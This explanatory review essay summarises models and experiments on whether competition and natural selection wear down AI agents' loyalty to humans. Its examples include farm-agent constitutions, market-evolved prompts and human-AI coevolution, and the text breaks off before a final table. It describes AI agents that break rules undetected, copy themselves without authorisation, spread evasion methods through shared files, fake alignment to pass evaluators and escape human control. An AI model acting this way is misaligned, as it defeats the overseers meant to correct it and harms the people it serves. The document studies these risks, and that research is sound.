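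A future won by locusts might have some value, since they would need science and intelligence to compete, and consciousness may come with these. Carlsmith considers this possible but thinks the risk of a very bad outcome is too high to allow unlimited competition.

### When the 99% are rivals

Even if humans and loyal AI hold 99% of the resources, that share may be divided among governments and companies that fear each other more than they fear a disloyal AI. The AI could then take resources from the weakest of them first. In the model of *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an AI has to take resources from weak holders before it has enough power to take them from strong ones.

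Suppose an AI has 1 unit and seven states have 0.9, 1.8, 3.6, 7.2, 14, 28 and 43.5. As in the coalition example above, the larger side wins every fight and absorbs the loser. The AI takes the smallest state and has 1.9, which is enough to take the next, and so on. After six victories it has 56.5 and can defeat the largest state. The two smallest states could have stopped it at the start by fighting together, because they had 2.7 between them. The AI also couldn't have won a first fight if every state had held more than 1.

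Human groups can also lose bargaining power by competing with each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from several identical human groups, competition leaves each group no better off than if it had made no deal. Suppose a chip is worth 10 to an AI and costs 1 to make. Two rival countries would undercut each other until the price was close to 1, whereas a single seller, or the two countries acting jointly, could charge nearly 10. So even if AI depends on humans as a group, most countries may have no leverage over it on their own.

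Some members of the majority may even help the minority. Christiano worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. A government losing to its neighbour might do this knowingly if the unaligned AI offered better weapons than a loyal one.

Christiano suggests lotteries as one way for human groups to coordinate. Ten groups with 1% each could pool their resources and draw lots for control of the full 10%. Each group's expected share is still 1%, and the winner can act on a larger scale. But nine groups end up with nothing, so the ten would probably agree only if they trusted one another to use the resources decently.

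### A small faction that grows faster

Even a peaceful minority can overtake the majority if it grows faster. Suppose a faction has 1% of resources and grows at *g*, while the other 99% grows at *h*. With continuous growth, they draw level after

*t* = ln(99)/(*g* − *h*)

years. If the rates are 7% and 5%, this is 4.595/0.02, or about 230 years. If they are 20% and 10%, it is about 46 years.

| | 7% against 5% | 20% against 10% |
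|---|---|---|
| Faction's share after 25 years | 1.6% | 11% |
| Years until it has 5% | 83 | 17 |
| Years until it draws level | 230 | 46 |
| Years until it has 99% | 460 | 92 |

A bigger majority delays this less than one might expect. A faction that started with 0.1% of resources instead of 1% would match the majority after 345 years at the slower rates and 69 years at the faster ones.

The faction could outgrow the majority just by saving more. Both sides could earn 7% a year, while people spent two percentage points of that on living well and the faction reinvested everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect a similar split among humans after full automation, with the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors in AI controlling nearly everything. But growth rates are unlikely to stay constant for 230 years. The faction might run short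 of land or energy, or the majority might adopt its methods.

Growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger would favour whoever is already ahead. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, argues that this could take the leading AI country above 99% of world output. Suppose each economy's growth rate is 5% multiplied by its size. A leader of size 2 starts out growing at 10% a year and a follower of size 1 at 5%. After five years their sizes are 4 and 1.3. After 9.9 years they are 200 and 2, so the leader's share has risen from 67% to 99%.

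Real growth couldn't continue like this, because the leader's economy in the example becomes infinite in the tenth year. Davidson also thinks the leader would have to try hard to outgrow everyone else. If it succeeded, one government could end up with nearly all of the 99% that humans hold, and its AI's loyalty to that government would do little to reassure other people.

### What a tax, a cap or a coalition would need

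A tax can stop a faction from catching up if it removes the difference in growth. At the slower rates, a tax of about 29% on the faction's profits would lower its growth from 7% to 5%, assuming that it reinvests the rest. At the faster rates, the tax would have to be 50%. Taxing both sides equally would only delay the faction. With a 29% tax on everyone, it would catch up in about 320 years instead of 230, if both sides reinvested all their remaining profits.

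A tax also needs an authority that can measure profits wherever they arise. If one country declines to collect it, the faction can move there. Trammell and Patel call a global progressive capital tax "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality, according to Economic Forces' reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). The reply lists international coordination and who really pays the tax among the difficulties.

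A cap on size would need less frequent action but better information. A limit of 5% wouldn't affect the faction for 83 years at the slower rates, or 17 at the faster ones. After that, an authority would have to confiscate the excess or prevent further growth. The faction could divide itself into companies that each stayed below the limit, so the authority would need to know which companies served the same principal.

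A coalition could instead refuse to trade with the faction. Suppose three of the faction's seven percentage points of growth come from trade with others. An embargo that stops more than two-thirds of this trade brings its growth below 5%. If countries accounting for over a third of the trade refuse to join, the faction still gains on the majority. Each country has a reason to hold out, because joining means losing its profits from the trade, and it gets most of the protection even if it doesn't join. A commenter on Davidson's argument thinks that even a small nation with a large enough head start in AI could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

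Christiano expects a majority to do more than copy, since it can stop a minority from doing something harmful. But this opportunity is temporary. A coalition of governments with half of the majority's resources would remain larger than the faction for about 195 years at the slower rates and 39 at the faster ones. Because the coalition would eventually lose this advantage, it also has a reason to attack early, as in the two-period example above.

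All three remedies need an enforcer that is stronger than the faction and stays loyal to the majority. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a superintelligent AI cooperates only when the model assumes a government that can credibly punish it. Without that government, the AI always either steals outright or skims off as much as it can without driving people away. Mohseni argues that once humans have no leverage left, only another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself could enforce such laws. A cap meant to last for centuries would then depend on the enforcing AI's loyalty.

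An enforcer strong enough to hold back every competitor could also become a tyrant or prevent useful change. Carlsmith takes these risks seriously but still thinks the best futures require considerable limits on locust-like values. An audience member suggested banning only those values and letting all others compete. Carlsmith agreed this would help if few other values turned out to have a dangerous advantage. The enforcer could then leave most agents alone, but it would still have to recognise a locust while it was small enough to stop.

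## Does competition among AI agents wear down their loyalty to humans?

Competition can wear down AI agents' loyalty to humans when serving humans slows an agent's spread. How much loyalty declines depends on who decides which agents get copied. If people decide, they can favour loyal agents, provided they can recognise them. If nobody decides, agents might still keep one another loyal by refusing to deal with disloyal ones, but when Chassang simulated this, loyalty declined under every set of rules he tried.

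### Why selection might favour selfish agents

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between states may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and have little regard for humans, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

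Selection occurs whenever agents differ, copies resemble their originals, and some agents are copied more than others. Suppose one company tells its agent "don't break the law" and a rival tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The two agents usually behave alike, but the rival's agent can also commit a crime when it would be profitable and nobody would notice. It earns slightly more, so other companies copy it.

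Even a small advantage adds up over enough generations. If 1% of agents start with the looser instruction and leave 1% more copies per generation than the rest, they make up half the population after about 460 generations. That many human generations would take more than 10,000 years, but if a new generation of agents appeared every hour, it would take less than three weeks.

In this argument, "selfish" describes behaviour that helps an agent spread while harming others, so an agent can be selfish without wanting anything for itself. But kindness can also help an agent spread, if people keep the assistants that treat them well. Selection harms humans only where the behaviour that spreads best is bad for them, so the argument is strongest for rule-breaking that helps an agent spread and is hard to detect.

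### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a competitive market would punish disloyal AI the way buyers normally punish a product that serves them badly. In their model, firms own machines, and the software in each machine determines how much of the machine's output goes into copies of itself and how much into goods for people. People can't edit the software, but they control the machines' electricity.

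Suppose a machine produces three units of output. An efficient machine spends one unit on a copy that will replace it and two on consumer goods. A faulty machine spends 1.1 units on copies and 1.9 on goods. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty one gets as much electricity as the others, and after 25 generations it has nearly 11 descendants.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for copies of the faulty machine. Its owner then earns only 1.9 from consumer goods but still pays 2 for electricity, so the owner unplugs it. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient market can be evolutionarily stable under these conditions.

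The result changes completely if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect. Smaller faults are harder to detect, and as a fault shrinks, the market's penalty for it falls much faster than its advantage. Suppose a fault of size *d* gives an advantage of *d* and brings an average penalty of 100*d*². A fault of 0.1 then has an advantage of 0.1 and a penalty of 1, so it dies out. A fault of 0.001 has an advantage of 0.001 and a penalty of only 0.0001, so it spreads. Raising the penalty to 10,000*d*² would stop that fault but not one of 0.00001. Ely and Szentes find that the only stable outcome is a market in which machines make only machines, leaving people nothing to consume.

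This loss of loyalty depends on letting machines copy their own code, errors included. If firms could install the code for every new machine from a verified master copy, each error would disappear after one generation.

### Wild or domesticated?

A dispute between biologists and philosophers is mainly about whether people will keep control of how AI systems are copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which open environments determine which ones do. AI could evolve faster than animals, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve its own design without waiting for lucky mutations.

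In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that people can select AI systems for docility and obedience, as breeders did with livestock, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones. They accept that feral AIs, which reproduce without human supervision, could be a grave danger. Boudry has since argued that this danger is further off than the biologists suggest, both in a letter to the biologists' journal and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

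In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare failures. For example, an agent that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but think it could take over once AIs copy themselves with variations.

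The domestication analogy has another weakness, because breeders select for what they want. People bred guard dogs to be loyal to their owners and dangerous to strangers. A company that keeps the most profitable agents may likewise end up with agents that are loyal to the company and cheat everyone else. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore gives more reason to expect obedient AI than AI that is loyal to humans in general.

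According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, the biologists want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and "absolute and complete". Like heavy monitoring, this would concentrate power in whoever held that control. It would also be hard to apply, because nobody has defined when a system becomes able to evolve. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators first agree on a reproducible way to measure this ability.

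### Farms that grow by giving less

Chassang examines what could happen if people wrote AI agents' initial principles but had no control afterward. His AI farmers trade hops and barley to brew beer, and share some of the beer with humans. Each farmer follows a "constitution" of up to ten short principles. The constitution is also the farm's only memory, where the farmer records which seeds grow well, so notes on seeds leave less room for promises to humans.

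Each round has three stages. First, each farm chooses between two kinds of seed. It then meets a farm that grows the other crop. The two farms read each other's constitutions and decide whether to trade, and they brew beer only if both agree. Finally, each farm divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. Some farms die every round, and the survivors take over the vacant land in proportion to how much beer they invested in expansion.

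This last step puts farms that share at a disadvantage. Suppose 90 farms give half their beer to humans, ten give nothing, and everyone trades with everyone. If each farm has one unit of beer, the sharers invest 45 units in total and the selfish farms invest 10. The selfish farms therefore win 18% of the vacant land, although they are only 10% of the farms. With 40 farms replaced each round, the selfish farms are in the majority after eight rounds.

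This makes loyalty to humans harder to sustain than cooperation within a human group. Groups whose members help one another may outgrow groups whose members don't, but giving beer to humans doesn't help the farms, so even a society of only loyal farms grows more slowly than a selfish one.

### Why most rules unravel

Refusing to trade with selfish farms isn't enough. As in the earlier example, farms that trade with everyone can spread and let selfish farms back in. Farms could also refuse partners that trade with selfish farms, but nobody would check whether they followed this extra rule, so a farm that dropped it would keep all its partners.

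Once enough farms had dropped the extra rule, farms could again trade with selfish ones without penalty. Adding more rules would only delay this, because nobody would check whether farms followed the last one. Chassang proves that no finite list of such rules gives evolutionarily stable alignment.

A population of selfish farms has no such weakness. A newcomer that shares half its beer grows half as fast as its neighbours, and one that refuses to trade with selfish farms can't brew anything.

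Norm enforcers avoid the unravelling because their rule covers itself, so a farm that drops any part of it loses every enforcer as a partner. If a share *ε* of the population consists of invaders and enforcers give a share *s* of their beer to humans, an enforcer invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *ε*) on average. An invader can trade only with other invaders, so it invests at most *ε*. Enforcers grow faster as long as

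*ε* < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)

Enforcers who give away half their beer can repel an invasion of up to a third of the population. When invaders make up 30% of the population, an enforcer invests 0.35 and an invader 0.30. At 40%, an enforcer invests 0.30 and an invader 0.40, and the enforcers die out.

### Why norm enforcers lose in the long run

Norm enforcers can survive a single invasion, but they do badly when mutations keep occurring. In a group of ten farms that are either enforcers or selfish, the selfish farms have the advantage unless at least seven are enforcers.

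Suppose that one farm is replaced at a time and mutations are very rare. A single selfish farm among nine enforcers then has about a 1 in 38 chance of taking over through a run of lucky replacements. A single enforcer among nine selfish farms has a 1 in 19,683 chance. Takeovers by selfish farms are therefore 512 times as likely, and the enforcers' long-run share of a population of *N* farms is

(1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1))

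For ten farms that share half their beer, this is about 0.2%. Sharing less helps a small group.

| Share of beer that enforcers give to humans | Largest invasion they can repel | Long-run share of enforcers among ten farms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 28% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 9% | About one in a billion |

In large groups even modest sharing fails. With 100 farms that give away 10%, the long-run share of enforcers is about 0.003%.

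However, the long run can be extremely long. Among 100 farms that share half, a single selfish mutant has about a four in a billion billion chance of taking over. If mutations really were that rare, a large society of enforcers could last far longer than anyone would need.

### Giving in when outnumbered

Enforcers lose because they keep sharing and refusing partners even when this only speeds up their own decline. Chassang's "pragmatic" norm enforcers relax both rules when they are in the minority. The next table uses one set of thresholds from his calculations and assumes that every other farm is selfish. The last two columns show how much of one unit of beer a farm invests on average.

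| Pragmatic farms in the population | Whom they trade with | Share given to humans | A pragmatic farm invests | A selfish farm invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Everyone | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | One another | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | One another | 25% | 0.675 | 0.10 |
| 100% | One another | 50% | 0.50 | None left |

Pragmatic farms never grow more slowly than selfish ones. Chassang proves that, under certain conditions on the thresholds, the population spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic. For ten farms with the thresholds above, his formulas give about 99%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary norm enforcers.

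This loyalty has a drawback, because humans get nothing from pragmatic farms until those farms make up 85% of the population. It is also hard to verify. While they are a minority, agents that promise to help humans once there are enough of them behave exactly like selfish agents, so people would have to trust the promise.

### Four constitutions in simulation

Chassang's simulation with gpt-6-luna had 100 farms. Each round, new farms replaced 40 of them and inherited their parents' constitutions. Every farm also had a 25% chance each round of having one principle rewritten using only its latest results, and then every farm revised its whole constitution. Chassang tested four starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each.

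Every set of instructions except the one for pragmatic norm enforcers required farms to always return at least half their beer to humans. Altruists had no rule about trade. Altruistic enforcers refused partners that didn't promise humans at least 40%, and norm enforcers also refused partners that didn't apply this rule themselves. Pragmatic norm enforcers gave humans 50% when their partner promised to share and 30% otherwise. They relaxed their trading rules whenever the average share given to humans in the previous round was below 40%.

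| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Total sent to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, but only slightly more beer, because they rejected so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers sent about 25% more beer than either group, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

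Sharing declined in all four groups, though the pragmatic group shared more than the other two groups of enforcers throughout. The farms' promises to humans grew weaker or more conditional, or gave way to advice about seeds and growth, but the farms rarely became openly selfish. They also kept refusing trades long after they had stopped sharing much, so there was less beer and humans got a smaller share of it.

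Pragmatic enforcers also did best in tests with two other models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini. The advantage of norm enforcers over altruistic enforcers was less reliable. In one variant with GPT-5-mini, norm enforcers sent humans 26.0% of their beer and altruistic enforcers 28.5%, although Chassang ran this variant only once.

It isn't clear how much of the decline came from competition. If the random rewrite is equally likely to hit any of the ten slots in a constitution, a given principle has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round. Without selection, it would have an 8% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Chassang chose high death and mutation rates to keep the experiment cheap. He reports no runs in which land went to farms at random. Such runs would show how much sharing declines through rewriting alone.

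### Can agents read one another's principles?

Norm enforcement depends on knowing a partner's principles before trading. A farm that copied the enforcers' constitution word for word but kept all its beer would find plenty of partners and invest twice as much as the enforcers did. As long as such fakes are rare, enforcers that give away half their beer have to recognise more than half of the fakes to stop them spreading, or more than 80% if they give away 80%.

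Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model follows it in every decision. Companies may also refuse to reveal the information needed to check. Agents could instead judge one another by their actions. This works for sharing, which leaves a record, but less well for the rule against trading with selfish farms. If only 1% of farms are selfish, a farm meets one about once in 100 rounds, so its partners may wait a long time to see whether it refuses to trade.

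Enforcement also requires many separate producers. A company that owned both hop and barley farms could brew its own beer and ignore a boycott. Chassang accepts that his approach can't work if production becomes highly concentrated. He thinks it could still work if a few companies supplied most of the language models, because agents built on the same model can follow different principles. But those agents might share a flaw that makes them all drop the same principle at once.

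### When ideas spread and agents don't

In Chassang's model, principles spread because successful farms acquire more farms, but he interprets the attack on Hugging Face as ideas spreading among existing agents. He compares these ideas to memes, Richard Dawkins's term for ideas that survive by passing from mind to mind. For example, the agent that started the shared message board passed on its findings and a mistaken idea of how the scoring worked, and later agents accepted both.

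Boycotting disloyal agents would do little against this kind of spread. A boycott works by slowing their growth, but an idea can reach a thousand agents through a single file even if no disloyal agent grows. Chassang compares this to the way bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to other species. He recommends finding the files that a rogue agent created or used and keeping them away from other agents.

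He also warns that if an agent repeatedly meets a weak defence, it can learn to get around it and pass the method on, just as low doses of antibiotics encourage resistance. A laboratory that runs risky experiments with poor security may therefore make everyone else's agents harder to control. He suggests training loyal agents to recognise bad conduct in others, keep the evidence and report it, since no central monitor can watch every interaction.

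### What happens when the market selects

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison missing from the farming simulation. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936) for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

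Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged 1 for each token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

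| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned this. Agents that wrote less stayed solvent longer but skipped the working they needed to get the right answer. By the end, prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

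The changes in the neutral condition weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting alone may push prompts towards longer and more careful work. If so, the charge for tokens overcame a tendency in the opposite direction. The charge also reduced diversity. In eight of the ten runs with the charge, every agent at the end was descended from a single founder.

The experiment supports both sides of the dispute over domestication. As Hendrycks argues, selection made agents worse for their customers without any agent wanting to cheat them. But a market that penalised errors produced accurate agents, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. The market that charged for tokens was an extreme case, because its customers paid full price for wrong answers. Real customers would probably notice bad arithmetic, but they might not notice if an agent became less careful about their privacy.

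### Learning what people reward

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. All copies of an agent face the same situation at the same time. Those that choose the action the environment rewards are copied, and the others disappear.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct, which takes five generations on average. The table shows a lineage's long-run growth if each successful copy leaves two new ones.

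| Copies that choose the task | Average growth per generation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | −21% |
| 100% | Dies out |

The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task, matching how often the environment rewards it. Brennan and colleagues prove that matching is the best policy at any frequency. If people never reward breaking a particular rule, the fastest-growing lineage never breaks it. The result depends on all copies facing the same uncertainty. If each copy faced independent uncertainty, the lineage in this example would grow fastest by always choosing the task.

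The proof doesn't guarantee that the winning behaviour is good, because selection favours whatever behaviour the environment rewards. In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, agents that ignore every rule of conduct grow fastest.

An agent can also learn these frequencies from experience, which Brennan and colleagues call socialisation when people give the rewards. Suppose an agent starts out undecided and counts what was rewarded. After people have rewarded good conduct 100 times, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. If it then spends 25 rounds in a test environment that rewards only the task, it breaks the rule 20% of the time, and after 100 rounds it does so 50% of the time. An agent previously rewarded for good conduct 1,000 times would need 1,000 such rounds to reach 50%. But an agent that remembers only its last 50 experiences would reach 50% after 25 rounds, however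 much it learned before.

A built-in ban on an action would survive any amount of later training. Brennan and colleagues think such a ban may be justified when a single violation could end an agent's deployment, but a mistaken ban can also do harm. In their model, a lineage that can never take a certain action dies out the first time the environment rewards only that action.

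## Can human and AI populations coexist in the long run?

Human and AI populations can coexist if AI systems keep needing people and people help only the systems that benefit them. Both conditions may weaken as AI grows. Chassang's farmers need nothing from humans, so sharing beer only slows them down. Real AI systems need people to supply electricity and chips and to make repairs, so helping people could be worthwhile for them.

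In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and so would treat them kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns this idea into a model in which each population affects the other's growth. They find that dependence alone isn't enough for the two populations to coexist in the long run.

### Helping humans as insurance

An "instance" in the model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI. Lo and Zhao call an instance aligned if it uses part of its resources to serve humans, such as through public health work. A self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more instances, so in normal times it multiplies faster than an aligned one.

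A single fault or power failure can bring down every instance in a lineage at once. Someone then has to restore them, often a human. If people restore aligned instances first, alignment puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in most years but helps it survive failures that might otherwise wipe it out.

The following illustration uses invented numbers, not the paper's. In normal years, which are 80% of the total, self-directed instances grow by a factor of 2 and aligned ones by 1.5. The other 20% of years bring a shock, after which the factors are 0.1 and 1. If a share *f* of a lineage's behaviour is aligned, its long-run growth rate is

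0.2 ln(0.1 + 0.9*f*) + 0.8 ln(2 − 0.5*f*)

This is highest when *f* is about 71%. The last column of the table assumes that people restore self-directed instances nearly as well as aligned ones, so that the self-directed instances' factor after a shock is 0.8.

| Aligned share of behaviour | Growth per year, self-directed factor 0.1 after a shock | Growth per year, self-directed factor 0.8 after a shock |
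|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 39% | 53% |
| 71% | 40% | 47% |
| 100% | 38% | 38% |

Self-directed instances have a higher average yearly growth factor, 1.62 compared with 1.4. But growth compounds, and a lineage that loses 90% of its instances needs more than three years of doubling to recover. Mixing the two kinds of behaviour avoids such losses, much as it did for the lineages that Brennan and colleagues studied.

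In the last column, the best share is zero. The AI still benefits from human help, but it gets nearly all of that help without doing anything for people.

### How accurate the help must be

The model's basic unit of time is a cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from about three months to a year. Four quantities determine how much alignment selection favours:

- *p* is the chance of a shock in each cycle.
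- *c* is the share of its resources that an instance gives up by being aligned.
- *s* is targeting accuracy. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *h* is the AI's capacity to restore itself, divided by the human capacity to restore it.

If people help only after shocks and *s* is above one half, the favoured share of aligned behaviour is

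*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second is the protection that a lineage gets for free, either because people help the wrong instances or because the lineage can restore itself.

Selection favours some alignment only if targeting accuracy exceeds a minimum:

*s* > [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *h*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

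The same condition sets a limit on autonomy:

*h* < (2*s* − 1)*p*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

Suppose shocks occur in 2% of cycles and alignment takes up 10% of resources. Selection then favours aligned behaviour only 20% of the time, even if targeting is perfect and the AI can't restore itself. Without self-restoration, targeting must be more than 85.5% accurate for alignment to persist. With perfect targeting, alignment disappears once the AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20% of people's capacity to restore it.

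Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. Suppose that in every normal cycle, people also give the instances they favour extra resources worth a share *B* of an instance's normal output. Selection then favours complete alignment if (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, however rare shocks are. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This is probably more practical, since customers pay for AI services every day but rarely have to rescue a whole lineage.

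Selection favours alignment only if the rewards go to the lineages that earned them. If aligned instances cure a disease and the healthier population builds more power stations, self-directed instances can use the electricity too, even though they didn't help cure the disease. A general improvement in human welfare therefore doesn't favour alignment.

### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection may favour some alignment but too little to sustain humanity. In the model, the human population grows at its own rate *γ*, plus or minus the effect of AI. A unit of aligned activity adds *β*₊ to human growth and a unit of self-directed activity subtracts *β*₋. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people, up to a limit *Λ*. The share of aligned behaviour that people need is

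*f*ᵣ = (*β*₋ − *γ*/*Λ*)/(*β*₊ + *β*₋)

If the influence of AI has no limit, *γ*/*Λ* is zero. People then need 50% alignment if self-directed activity does as much harm as aligned activity does good, and 10% if it does a ninth as much. For a required share between zero and *p*/*c*, the two conditions become stricter:

*s* > [(1 − *p*)(1 + *h*) + *p*/*c* − *f*ᵣ] / [1 − *p* + 2(*p*/*c* − *f*ᵣ)]

*h* < (2*s* − 1)(*p*/*c* − *f*ᵣ)/(1 − *p*) − (1 − *s*)

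The table applies them to the example above, with a required share of 10%.

| | For any alignment to survive | For enough alignment to sustain humans |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting accuracy, if AI can't restore itself | Above 85.5% | Above 91.5% |
| AI's restoration capacity relative to humans', if targeting is perfect | Below 20.4% | Below 10.2% |

With 88% accuracy, for example, AI would keep doing some good but not enough. If it could also outgrow humans without their help, the human population would eventually fall to zero. If people needed 50% alignment, no level of accuracy would save them here, because help after shocks can't sustain more than 20% alignment.

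Lo and Zhao tested how demanding these conditions are by drawing 400,000 random combinations of values, with shocks in 0.1% to 5% of cycles and alignment using 2% to 50% of resources. Even though the AI couldn't restore itself, selection favoured some alignment in only 7.9% of the draws and enough alignment for humans in 2.4%. Adding a normal-cycle reward worth 20% of an instance's output raised that 2.4% to 36.4%.

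The ranges are guesses, so the 2.4% is not the probability that humanity survives, and comparing the effects of different changes is more informative. The reward helped more than any single change to the ranges for shocks, cost, accuracy or the required share. The best of those changes raised the figure to 20.1%.

### Outgrowing human help

AI lineages can become less dependent on people by investing in their own recovery. Suppose shocks occur in 5% of cycles, full alignment uses 10% of a lineage's resources, and targeting is 95% accurate. Each unit of resources spent on helping people then brings nine units of extra restoration. If a unit spent on backups and spare servers provides only eight, selection favours about 45% alignment and no backups, but if it provides ten, selection favours backups and no alignment. The lineage spends about 4.5% of its resources on protection in both cases,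 but none of that spending benefits people in the second case.

The change is abrupt because the two kinds of protection serve the same purpose, and selection favours the one that uses fewer resources. A modest improvement in backup technology could therefore greatly change behaviour.

Dependence can also weaken without any new technology, because a growing AI population has to share the available human help. In the earlier example, shocks came in 2% of cycles, the cost was 10% and targeting was perfect. Suppose people can restore a million instances after each shock, and another 5% of instances recover by themselves.

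| AI instances | Self-restoration relative to human help | Favoured share of aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 15% |
| 2 million | 10% | 10% |
| 4.1 million | 20.5% | 0% |

If the AI population can keep growing without human help, it eventually stays above this limit and alignment never returns. If it can't, shocks keep shrinking it, and alignment may return.

The risk that human help will be diluted in this way depends on what tends to fail. Spare chips and repair crews can serve only so many machines, but a software patch can fix every copy at once.

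### Why people may stop targeting their help

Finding out which AI systems benefit people is a public good, like checking an AI's work in Hila's model, because people who don't make the effort still share the benefit. Lo and Zhao divide humans into two inherited types, those who target their help at AI systems that benefit people and those who help indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, targeters make more effort for the same benefits, so they die out and AI no longer has a reason to stay aligned.

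If targeters keep some of the benefit for themselves, the result can depend on how many targeters there are at the start. In the example with a 2% shock rate and a 10% cost, at least 71% of people must target their help perfectly before selection favours any alignment. Below that level, targeters bear that cost and gain nothing from it. If the private benefits are large enough, there is a second, higher threshold above which targeting spreads to everyone.

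These human types are hard to take literally, because human generations last 25 to 30 years but people can change their shopping habits in a week. Faster change doesn't solve the problem, though, since people can also copy a neighbour who has stopped checking. Institutions might solve it, because a public inspector paid from taxes can target help on everyone's behalf. Lo and Zhao acknowledge leaving out such institutions.

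### Growth and decline that feed on themselves

A larger human population may be able to offer AI more help. If AI can partly restore itself, more human help makes alignment more worthwhile, which helps the human population grow. The process can also run in reverse, with a smaller population offering less help and AI becoming less aligned.

Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from the same starting point. In 52% of them, alignment took no more than ten human generations to reach the level that humans needed. The AI population suffered five shocks during the first human generation in one successful run, but only one shock in an unsuccessful run, where the human population declined towards zero.

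In the model, more frequent infrastructure failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI, which gave the human population time to expand until its help was valuable enough. If the model is right, making AI infrastructure more reliable could be bad for humanity, at least while AI is poorly aligned.

In the model, AI that can't restore itself at all never drives humanity to extinction. Its alignment doesn't depend on the size of the human population and may remain too low. But as people decline, AI loses the help it needs to recover from shocks and shrinks too, so people can recover. This protection disappears if AI learns to maintain itself.

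### When penalties reward pretence

People can also influence AI by limiting which systems companies may copy. In the model, evaluators try to identify self-directed instances and reduce their copies by a penalty *π*. They misjudge aligned and self-directed instances equally often, with probability *ε*. Lo and Zhao compare four types, leaving out shocks and rewards:

- A self-directed instance takes its chances with the evaluators.
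- A compliant instance helps people at cost *c*.
- A display instance pays to look aligned but doesn't help.
- An escape instance pays to copy itself where people can't control it.

In the next table, compliance reduces the number of copies an instance makes by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. The figures are the number of copies each type makes, with the number for a self-directed instance without penalties set to 1.

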